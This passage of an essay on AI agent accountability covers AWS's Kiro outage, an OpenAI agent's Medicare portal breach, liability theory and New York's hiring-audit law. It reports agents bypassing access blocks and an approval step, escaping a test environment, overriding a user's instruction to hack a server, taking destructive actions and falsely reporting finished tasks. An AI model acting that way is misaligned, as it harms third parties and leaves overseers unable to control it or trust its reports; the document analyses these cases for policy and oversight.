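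### Amazon blames its own permissions

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies and sells them tools for managing access, so Amazon should know its own permissions better than a small company would. In December 2025, part of AWS went down after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. They said that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The agent reportedly had the same permissions as the engineers using it. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but did not in this case.

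Amazon called the report inaccurate. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the brief interruption had affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also denied that a second incident in the report had affected AWS. An AWS employee had told the newspaper the outages were small but "entirely foreseeable".

Amazon offered this explanation to clear its AI product, and it may well be true. But it's a poor defence of Amazon as a deployer, because permissions are the easiest thing for an organisation to check. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected", so somebody was wrong about what the engineer, and therefore the agent, could do.

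Amazon adds that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. The permissions would have allowed it, but an engineer might not have chosen to delete the environment to solve the same problem. Neither side has published anything that settles this question. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, a control that works whether a person or an agent makes the change.

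### The Medicare portal

It's harder to know what an agent can reach when it has access to the open internet. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent bypassed the blocks and opened non-public files.

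The files included aggregate health statistics and parts of the portal's internal programs, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
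| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach | 53 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

(Officials originally dated the breach to 18 June. The discovery date comes from Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), and the tabled documents show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August.)

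OpenAI built and ran the agent itself, so no vendor was withholding information from it. The company still took 53 days to find the breach, and found it only through a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI began that review after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, the Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Services Australia hadn't noticed it either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

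The next 30 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach but hadn't told the government. When it did write, it used an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. OpenAI and Anthropic later acknowledged to parliament that companies could choose whether to report such a breach, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

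OpenAI apologised in September and promised an Australian task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the incident should not have happened and that the company's response had fallen short. According to Infobae, he said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet unexpectedly. He said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours.

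That is one case, described by the company itself. But if real-time monitoring can catch such a breach in two days, most of the 53-day delay was due to OpenAI's choice of what to monitor.

No company could list every website an agent might break into, because that depends on flaws in other people's software. But OpenAI could have known that no such list was possible for an agent with open internet access, and it could have restricted the agent to approved sites or stored copies of web pages. Organisations can usually limit what a system can reach even when they can't list all of it.

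A search of old records can also miss incidents. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same committee that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. The value of that result depends on how many such cases the search would have caught. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to find agent failures in Reddit posts and compared its results with human judgements on 95 posts. About 95% of the failures it flagged were real, but it missed about a third of those that people had identified. Searching an agent's logs is a different task, so these rates won't carry over. A company that reports finding nothing should still say how well its search detects incidents it already knows about.

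### Following the keys

Crane's agent got much further than he intended because it could reach a key. A list of the permissions an organisation has granted is therefore only a starting point for working out what its system can reach.

Suppose the insurer's claims model has an account that can read one shared folder. Someone searches the folder for passwords and tokens and finds two, one for a printing service and one, in an old spreadsheet, for the payments system. The payments system stores the login for the company's bank. The list of permissions shows only one folder, but the model could in principle use what is in that folder to reach the bank. The insurer has to keep searching until it finds no new passwords or tokens, then remove the ones the model doesn't need.

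The search won't find undiscovered flaws in software, and it goes out of date when an employee saves another password in the folder. But the insurer can repeat it every week and automate most of it. It also doesn't require anyone to guess what the model might do with a key.

### Ordinary organisations

Amazon and OpenAI have far more expertise than most organisations that use AI. A press release by the Australian opposition politician Alex Hawke, *Labor's Secrecy Culture Extends to AI*, gives weak evidence of how others are doing. It cites University of Sydney researchers who found that fewer than half of the federal agencies they examined had published the statements about their use of AI that a government policy required by February 2025. Hawke has a reason to make the government look bad, and an agency may know what it uses without having published it. But an agency has to take stock of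 its systems to write an accurate statement, and some of those without one may never have done so.

Organisations also learn about failures from their staff, but staff memories are a poor guide. Mittal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, found that experienced users of agents often could not recall the different ways their agents had failed. Concrete scenarios helped them remember. If the insurer asks its claims staff whether the model has caused problems, it may hear about one or two recent annoyances. It would learn more by asking whether the model has ever reported sending a letter that was never sent.

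Even then, staff can't report failures they don't notice. Agents that kept running without making progress were among the failures these users had experienced most often, while exposure of sensitive information was the failure the fewest had encountered. Leaks may be rare or just hard to see, so an insurer whose staff report none should check the model's outgoing messages before assuming there are none.

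### What tests can show

An organisation can also look for failures deliberately. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. The agents ran on isolated machines and had email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Some followed instructions from people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions. One agent that was supposed to keep a secret disabled its own email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

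Several agents reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed they hadn't. An organisation therefore can't rely on an agent's own reports to find out how the agent fails. The insurer should compare its model's reports with the bank's record of payments and the mail server's record of letters sent.

Shapira and colleagues gave the agents few restrictions. They describe eleven selected cases, along with some in which the agents resisted. They point out that a single example is enough to demonstrate a weakness, so their study shows that these failures can happen in a realistic setting, but it doesn't estimate how often they do.

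Showing that a failure is rare takes far more evidence. Suppose the insurer tests its model on 3,000 old claims and finds no serious failures. If the model fails seriously on a share *p* of claims, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in 1,000, so at the usual 95% confidence level the test rules out only higher failure rates. At 400 claims a day, the model could still fail seriously once every two and a half days.

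The insurer would need about 438,000 tests without a serious failure to show, with the same confidence, that such failures happen less than once a year, or less than once in 146,000 claims. The result would also depend on future claims resembling the old ones and on the vendor leaving the model unchanged. A new kind of phone or fraud could make the result worthless.

Limits on access don't depend on such estimates. If the payments system rejects anything above 500 euros from the model's account, and the model has no other way to pay, the model can't pay 3,000 euros on any claim, including kinds of claim nobody has imagined. The insurer should still try a payment of 501 euros to check that the limit works. Amazon and PocketOS were each wrong about their access, and a similar test might have revealed the mistake.

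### What a duty to know can require

After the Medicare breach, Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded", according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That is a fair standard for what a system can reach, because an organisation that connects a model to its accounts can be expected to know which accounts and keys the model can access and which actions would be irreversible. Not checking is a failure of care, even if nobody could have foreseen what the model would do with the access.

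Burke's standard is too harsh if it means foreseeing every strange thing a model might do. An organisation can fairly be expected to test the model's behaviour on cases like its own, record what it didn't test and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. The tests will miss some failures, so it also has to limit the model's access enough that the organisation could survive one. The amount of testing should depend on the harm at stake, so a hospital owes far more than a firm whose agent books meeting rooms.

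The duty should include noticing problems quickly. The 53 days OpenAI took would be too long for any system that can act outside its owner's network. A small company doesn't have billions of runs to review, and it can check a short daily list of what its agent deleted, paid or sent outside the company.

A company the size of PocketOS could do all of this. Searching for stray keys, testing them and restoring a backup might take a few days, much less time than rebuilding three months of bookings. But a small customer depends on its suppliers for some of these facts, and Railway made one of them hard to discover. Suppliers should have to state plainly what each key can do. Until they do, a company that can't tell what a key allows should assume it allows everything and keep it away from the agent.

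## Who should bear a loss nobody foresaw?

Suppose the insurer has searched its folders for stray keys, tested its claims model on thousands of old files and limited what the model can reach, and the vendor has been just as careful. To price a replacement phone, the model looks up a retailer's website. Its queries trigger an unknown fault in the retailer's software, and the retailer loses its stock records, which costs it 2 million euros. Everyone took reasonable care, but the retailer bears the loss unless the law moves it to someone else.

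Who should pay for a loss nobody foresaw is a separate question from whether anyone is to blame for it. Motor insurers pay for many crashes without anyone deciding that the driver behaved badly, and a driver can deserve blame for a near miss that caused no loss. Philosophers have written mostly about blame, and civil courts deal mostly with payment.

### The responsibility gap

The philosophical dispute goes back to *The responsibility gap* (2004), in which Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of what learning machines do. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An operating manual gives the operator that control by describing what the machine will do. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns a house down, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles aren't supposed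 to explode.

A machine that keeps learning while in use doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Nobody ordered the lift to do that. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The delay wasn't simply a defect either, because errors are a necessary part of learning by trial and error.

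However, the tower's owner did choose a lift that learns by making mistakes. Matthias partly accepts this, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He answers that there may be no safer alternative and that society can't do without these machines. That may be true of 16 lifts serving 90 floors, but the insurer could keep employing clerks instead.

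Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame. A gap in moral accountability arises when, for example, a doctor can't explain to a patient why she reached a diagnosis, and a gap in public accountability arises when a government agency can't explain its decisions to citizens. The fourth gap, in active responsibility, arises when the people who build or use a system don't recognise a duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it.

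The distinction matters because paying the victim closes none of these gaps by itself. A fund could compensate everyone an AI system harms without giving the system's engineers any more reason to prevent the next accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think the culpability gap is narrower than Matthias suggests. A manager at a car company who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour can fairly be blamed for that decision, even if she couldn't have predicted the crash.

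Others doubt that there is a problem to solve. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. The comparison is hard to apply because there is not yet a settled standard of reasonable care for AI agents, as there is for bridges. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap, because moral responsibility is flexible enough to take in new kinds of technology. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that such gaps are sometimes welcome. That might comfort an official who has to choose between two deserving patients, but it gives the retailer little help in working out who should bear the loss.

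The most useful position for an organisation is Kiener's in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), which separates having to answer for a harm from deserving blame for it. Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be appalling if the driver shrugged and called it bad luck. He owes the parents an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care and perhaps an apology. On Kiener's view, anyone who causes a type of harm they had an obligation to guard against owes such an answer, even if they met the obligation in full.

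With a self-driving lorry, the engineers, testers, regulators and users may all meet that condition, so Kiener concludes that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. This brings back the problem of many hands, since a family that can question 12 people may get 12 partial answers. In a later book, Kiener (2025) explores whether people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are. The insurer could apply this by announcing in advance that its head of claims will answer for whatever the model does. This couldn't make her blameworthy for an accident she had no way to prevent, but the retailer would know whom to ask.

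All of these views are compatible with compensating the retailer. Matthias himself points out that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

### Risk, type and manner of harm

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's IMDA, examines in detail who should pay. It summarises discussions between March and May among more than 20 members of the country's legal community, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but makes no specific recommendations. Most of the group thought existing law could handle many cases, although claimants would struggle to prove them.

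In law, a loss that "nobody foresaw" can mean three things. The first is that nobody foresaw a *risk* that using the agent could hurt anyone. If that risk was unforeseeable, there is no duty of care. The second is that people foresaw some harm but not its *type*, such as physical injury or financial loss. A victim can recover only for types of harm that were foreseeable. The third is that people foresaw the type of harm but not the *manner* in which it happened, which generally doesn't need to be foreseeable.

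The British case behind this rule, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), shows why. Workers left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy took a lamp to explore, the lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The boy won because anyone could have predicted that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp, even though nobody could have predicted an explosion.

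IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company running it may never have imagined theft, but it knew that a trading agent could lose people money. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is similar. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recounts that the agent escaped from its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI could hardly have listed that vulnerability in advance, but it had told the system to attempt advanced attacks and had weakened its tendency to refuse them, and a break-in is the type of harm to expect from those decisions.

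So when a company says nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, it will often mean the manner in which the harm happened. The rule's weakness is that the result depends on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. "Financial loss" covers nearly everything a claims model could do wrong, while "loss of stock records after a price query" covers only what happened to the retailer. A fair description would be damage to another company's data by automated traffic. Anyone who sends software to other people's websites can foresee that, so the insurer would have to defend itself by showing that it took care.

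Some harms will still be of a kind nobody could have foreseen. IMDA mentions an agent that began diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The law firm Hogan Lovells, commenting on IMDA's paper, notes that when everyone took reasonable precautions and an agent still causes unpredictable harm, whoever suffers the loss currently bears it.

### Is unpredictability itself foreseeable?

Some members of the Singapore group replied that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen that something unexpected may happen and has accepted the risk. How much freedom to give an agent is also a design choice. The group heard about an agent that had fixed a software bug but needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix. A company that knows of such cases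 can't claim to be surprised when its own agent does the same.

This argument is valid up to a point, but it can't establish negligence by itself. IMDA points out that the law requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, and "something unexpected" isn't a type of harm. Foreseeing a harm also doesn't make someone careless. Every lorry driver knows that lorries sometimes hit people, but a driver who takes every precaution isn't negligent. If knowing that agents are unpredictable were enough to make a company liable whatever precautions it took, that would in effect be strict liability, and it would be better to argue for it openly.

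The argument is more useful for deciding what counts as care, because it strengthens the case for limiting what an agent can reach.

### Alice's agent under negligence

IMDA tests both rules on the class-booking agent described earlier, which broke into a server at midnight to get its user's details. The user, Alice, gets the agent from Company Y, which states in its terms that the agent may take unexpected actions and that she remains responsible for them. She has told the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. The server belongs to a cloud provider, Z, which has industry-standard security. The break-in disrupts Z's service and leaks customers' data, and some of those customers suffer identity theft.

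To win in negligence, Z and its customers have to get past four obstacles:

| What they must prove | Difficulty the group found |
|---|---|
| Someone owed them a duty of care | Y may have no close relationship with them, and a duty to everyone an agent might affect would be a duty to the world at large |
| That party fell below a reasonable standard | Nobody has settled what level of safeguards is reasonable |
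| The failure caused the loss | The model's training, Y's design and Alice's instructions all shaped what the agent did |
| The loss wasn't too remote | Hacking may be too abnormal a step for an assistant that books restaurants |

The second obstacle may be the hardest. The model's developer may have trained it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclosed where that training falls short. Y may have tested the agent and given users a way to approve its actions. If so, it is hard to say what either did wrong. The company that supplied the browser tool can say that the tool worked correctly, because it clicked where the agent told it to.

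Alice had already told the agent to ask first. She could also have stayed up to watch it, but that would have defeated the purpose of delegating the booking. The group suggested judging her by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", which she surely meets. The agent's reasoning log also supports her case. It shows that the agent considered her instruction and overrode it, so a better-worded instruction probably wouldn't have helped. But a court would be unwise to rely solely on a model's own account of its reasons.

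IMDA accepts that everyone in the story may have taken reasonable care. In that case Z and its customers get nothing.

### Alice's agent under strict liability

Under strict liability, victims would only have to show that the agent caused their losses. The group considered making several parties liable together, such as the developer, Y and any business that deploys the agent. A victim could claim from any of them, and they would then divide the bill according to how much control each had. Or the law could name one party to pay first, perhaps the richest or the one closest to the harm, and let it recover shares from the rest. Either way, victims wouldn't have to wait for experts to settle disputes about training data.

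In the common-law case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. The resulting rule makes landowners liable without fault when something dangerous they have brought onto their land escapes. Some of the group found this a helpful analogy for an agent that does something unexpected. Others objected to classing AI agents as dangerous things. Their objection seems reasonable for an agent that can only book restaurants, but less so for one that can break into servers.

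Critics in the group worried most about open-ended liability. An agent's mistakes can spread to thousands of strangers, whereas a burst reservoir floods only the land below it, and companies might avoid useful products rather than accept unlimited risk. The group discussed limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or to dealings with consumers, capping the amount, or covering only losses within one or two "hops" of the agent. Limiting liability by hops needs care, because if the cloud company Z is one hop away and its customers are two, a one-hop limit would compensate Z but not the customers whose identities were stolen.

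They also worried that users would become careless if someone else always paid, and that the rule would treat companies that invest in safety the same as those that don't. The worry about users is fair, but a court could address it by reducing the compensation of anyone who was careless, or by letting Y recover from a reckless user. The worry about companies is weaker, because a company that invests in safety should cause fewer accidents and so pay less often.

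### The cost of a safeguard

American judges have an unusually explicit test for how much care is reasonable. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss.

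Suppose a safeguard costs the insurer 30,000 euros a year and would completely prevent a 2-million-euro loss like the retailer's:

| Chance of the loss each year | Expected loss each year | Is it careless to omit the safeguard? | Who bears the loss under negligence? | Who bears it under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40,000 euros | Yes | The insurer | The insurer |
| 1% | 20,000 euros | No | The retailer | The insurer |

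At 1%, the insurer has no financial reason to buy the safeguard even under strict liability, because paying an average of 20,000 euros a year in compensation is cheaper than spending 30,000 on the safeguard. At 2%, the insurer should buy it under either rule. In this example, the two rules lead to the same precautions and differ only in who pays when an accident still happens.

That result assumes that the insurer and the court both know the probability of an accident, but with a new system neither does. If 100 similar companies ran the same system for a year, and accidents were independent, the chance of seeing none would be about 37% at a true rate of 1% and about 13% at a true rate of 2%. A year without accidents would therefore be weak evidence of whether the true rate was above or below the dividing line of 1.5%. In a negligence case, the retailer's 2 million euros could depend on a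 probability that nobody can measure, whereas a court applying strict liability wouldn't need to know it.

The test works even less well for a danger nobody has thought of, because nobody has included it in the sum. A company that is liable only for negligence has little reason to look for dangers its competitors have also missed, since it can say that no reasonable company knew of them. Under strict liability it pays for those accidents too, so finding the danger first saves it money. This is the strongest argument for strict liability when the problem is ignorance rather than known risks that cost too much to prevent.

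Either rule works only if people act on it. DeBardeleben stresses that they must turn the threat of liability into a preventive control, such as a spending limit, before the model acts, because otherwise liability takes effect only after the damage.

### How much to use a system

The economist Steven Shavell identified another difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Courts in negligence cases ask how carefully someone acted, but seldom whether they should have done the activity less often. A careful driver who makes twice as many trips causes roughly twice as many unavoidable accidents and is liable for none of them.

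Suppose each batch of price checks saves the insurer 30 euros and, despite every reasonable precaution, causes an average of 40 euros' worth of damage to other companies' systems. Under negligence, the insurer runs every batch, because it keeps the 30 euros and the other companies bear the 40. Under strict liability, it would lose 10 euros on each batch, so it would run a batch only if doing so saved it more than 40. This matters more for software than for drivers, because a company can run a million extra batches by changing a setting, while a driver can only drive for so many hours a day.

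Under strict liability, victims can sometimes reduce the harm by changing what they do, but full compensation gives them less reason to try. Z, for example, could block AI agents from parts of its service. An insurer may also use its model too little if it bears all the harm while others share the benefit, perhaps because claimants are paid sooner. The complaint that strict liability discourages innovation can therefore be justified when others share the benefit, but it is weak when the deployer keeps most of it.

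### What insurers will cover

Strict liability is much easier to defend if companies can insure against it. If 100 companies each face a 1% yearly chance of a 2-million-euro loss, and their accidents are independent, an insurer can expect about one claim a year and charge each company 20,000 euros plus a share of its own costs.

But if all 100 use the same model, one fault could hit every company at once. The average cost is the same, but the insurer now faces a 1% chance of paying 200 million euros in a single year. That risk is much harder to carry, which helps explain why parts of the industry have tried to avoid it. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that point. In January 2026,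 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover.

Other insurers saw a chance to sell cover. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, began offering it through Lloyd's of London to companies facing claims because an AI tool had underperformed. The policy pays only if the tool does worse than was expected when the cover began, so it doesn't cover every mistake. It suits a model whose accuracy gradually declines, but may not help when a system that otherwise performs normally makes a single bizarre and expensive mistake, the case that worried the group in Singapore.

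Both sides can cite these exclusions. Opponents of strict liability can argue that it would impose a risk even insurers don't want. Its supporters can reply that the risk exists under either rule, and that a negligence rule leaves it with a retailer who knows less about the model than any insurer does.

### What would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Nobody has good figures on how often agents cause serious losses despite reasonable care. If such losses are rare and small, the choice of rule hardly matters, and a simple fund could pay for them. Insurers' claims records would help if they included the precautions each company had taken. It would also help to compare Europe, which has new strict liability rules for defective software, with places that rely mainly on negligence. If European companies adopt AI at a similar rate and have fewer accidents, the fear that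 strict liability discourages innovation will look exaggerated.

Data cannot show which of two careful parties should bear a loss of 2 million euros. IMDA suggests considering who benefited, what risks were disclosed and who reasonably relied on the agent. In the retailer's case, the insurer should pay on all three counts. It chose to use the model and keeps the savings, while the retailer gained nothing, received no warning and never agreed to deal with the model.

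Alice also chose to use an agent, but she can't test or insure it, and a claim for Z's losses would bankrupt her. Company Y can spread the cost across its customers through its prices, so it should pay Z and the people whose data leaked. It should then recover a share from the developer if the fault lay in the model. A cap would make this liability easier to insure, but the victims would still bear any losses above it unless a public fund covered them.

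## Do notice and audit duties change conduct?

Even if the insurer has to pay the retailer 2 million euros, the money arrives after the stock records are gone. Laws that require notices, audits and impact assessments are meant to prevent harm by making organisations examine their systems and tell people about them beforehand. Those who put reasons and appeals first and those who put control first both count on these duties to change what organisations do. Critics expect organisations to file the paperwork and carry on as before, and would rather rely on lawsuits under existing law.

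The best-studied test of notice and audit duties is New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024).

### What Local Law 144 requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on their website, and tell candidates that they use it.

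The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. American federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

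Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that the city's guidance doesn't require employers to act on audit results. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The drafters relied on publicity, expecting applicants to avoid employers with biased tools and employers to demand fairer ones.

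The law also covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

An employer that gives a model's score 40% of the weight, and interviews and experience 30% each, needs an audit, but an employer that uses the same model and weighs all three equally does not. Applicants can't see the weights, and each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit. A lawyer told ION Analytics for its *NYC AI Audit Law* that several clients put their audits aside once the final rules of April 2023 changed the definition of which tools need one.

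An employer can also misjudge how much it relies on a model. A recruiter who reads only the 100 applications a model ranks highest may believe that her interviews influence hiring more than the ranking does, even though the ranking eliminated every other applicant.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

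The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Others may have been looking for an auditor, sent their notices by email, or posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer owed one. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

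Only nine of 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. That may be rational, because anyone suing the employer for discrimination can use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence.

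The threat of a fine has to outweigh the risk that an audit leads to a discrimination suit. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum fine of 547,500 dollars a year, at 1,500 dollars a day. If an audit costs 20,000 dollars (an invented figure), an employer that cares only about money would buy one only if it expected at least a 3.7% chance of paying the full fine. Fear of a suit would raise that threshold.

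Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Just over half of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, which is compatible with the earlier result because each audit contains many ratios. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, although an employer that had stopped using its tool wouldn't have needed a new one.

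Gerchick and colleagues also found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio would fall to 0.6 if the tool had rejected them all and rise to about 1.27 if it had selected them all. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that the researchers could check might have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

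Some audits used invented applicants, in at least one case with randomly generated scores. An employer could comply by posting such an audit without learning anything about its own hiring.

The law did change what some employers do. One told Wright and colleagues that it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) cites an employment lawyer who said some companies had stopped using AI in hiring, though he gave no numbers. Some of his clients worried that they would now reach fewer diverse candidates. If recruiters at the companies that stopped using AI are more biased than the software was, the law made hiring there less fair.

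### An enforcer that waited for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

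All 32 companies had already published audits, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. So the 17 potential violations came from companies that had at least tried to comply. The sample did not include companies that had posted nothing, where the most serious breaches would be.

The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff rang the city's 311 line to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Few applicants would complain even if the line worked, because people who don't know that software rejected them can't know that an audit is missing.

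The department had little capacity for anything else. Its commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that conducts these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

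WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (November 2026) reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who made algorithmic decisions an early priority. That makes inspections more likely, but the definition still lets employers exempt themselves. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists the consumer protection rules that the department planned to change by June 2027, which cover hidden fees and funeral prices but not hiring tools.

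Other states haven't copied New York's audit requirement. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027 but not bias audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Its law also allows courts to consider an employer's anti-bias testing when someone sues for discrimination. This could give employers a reason to test their tools and keep the results, whereas New York's law gives them a reason to hide bad ones. Illinois has required employers to give notice since January 2026, but by June it had postponed the rules on what a notice must contain.

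### Public registers

A government can more easily require its own departments to disclose the systems they use. Canada does so through published impact assessments. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department will reduce it. The answers determine the system's impact level, and the department must update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change.

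Compliance with Canada's algorithmic impact assessment process started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that the only assessment submitted had come from the Treasury Board, which runs the scheme. By August 2024, the federal police and the departments responsible for employment, transport and veterans had used the process, according to Kaye (2024) in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*.

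So departments do fill in the form, but a completed form doesn't show that anyone changed or dropped a project because of it. Publishing the first assessment alongside the final one would help. Readers could then see whether a benefits office had lowered its system's impact level by leaving refusals to staff or had only reworded its answers. Rewording is a real risk because the department that answers the questions also has to meet the stricter requirements that come with a high score.

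New York City's list of the algorithms its agencies use has a similar weakness. State auditors criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of them. A longer list could mean better reporting or more algorithms, and no one can tell which without checking what agencies actually run.

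### Do lawsuits work better?

Critics of these duties would let injured people sue under existing laws. The leading American case over automated denials of care began in 2023, when the families of two people who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth. Both had belonged to its Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run and mostly cover older Americans. The families say UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to cut off care after hospital stays, overriding doctors' judgement.

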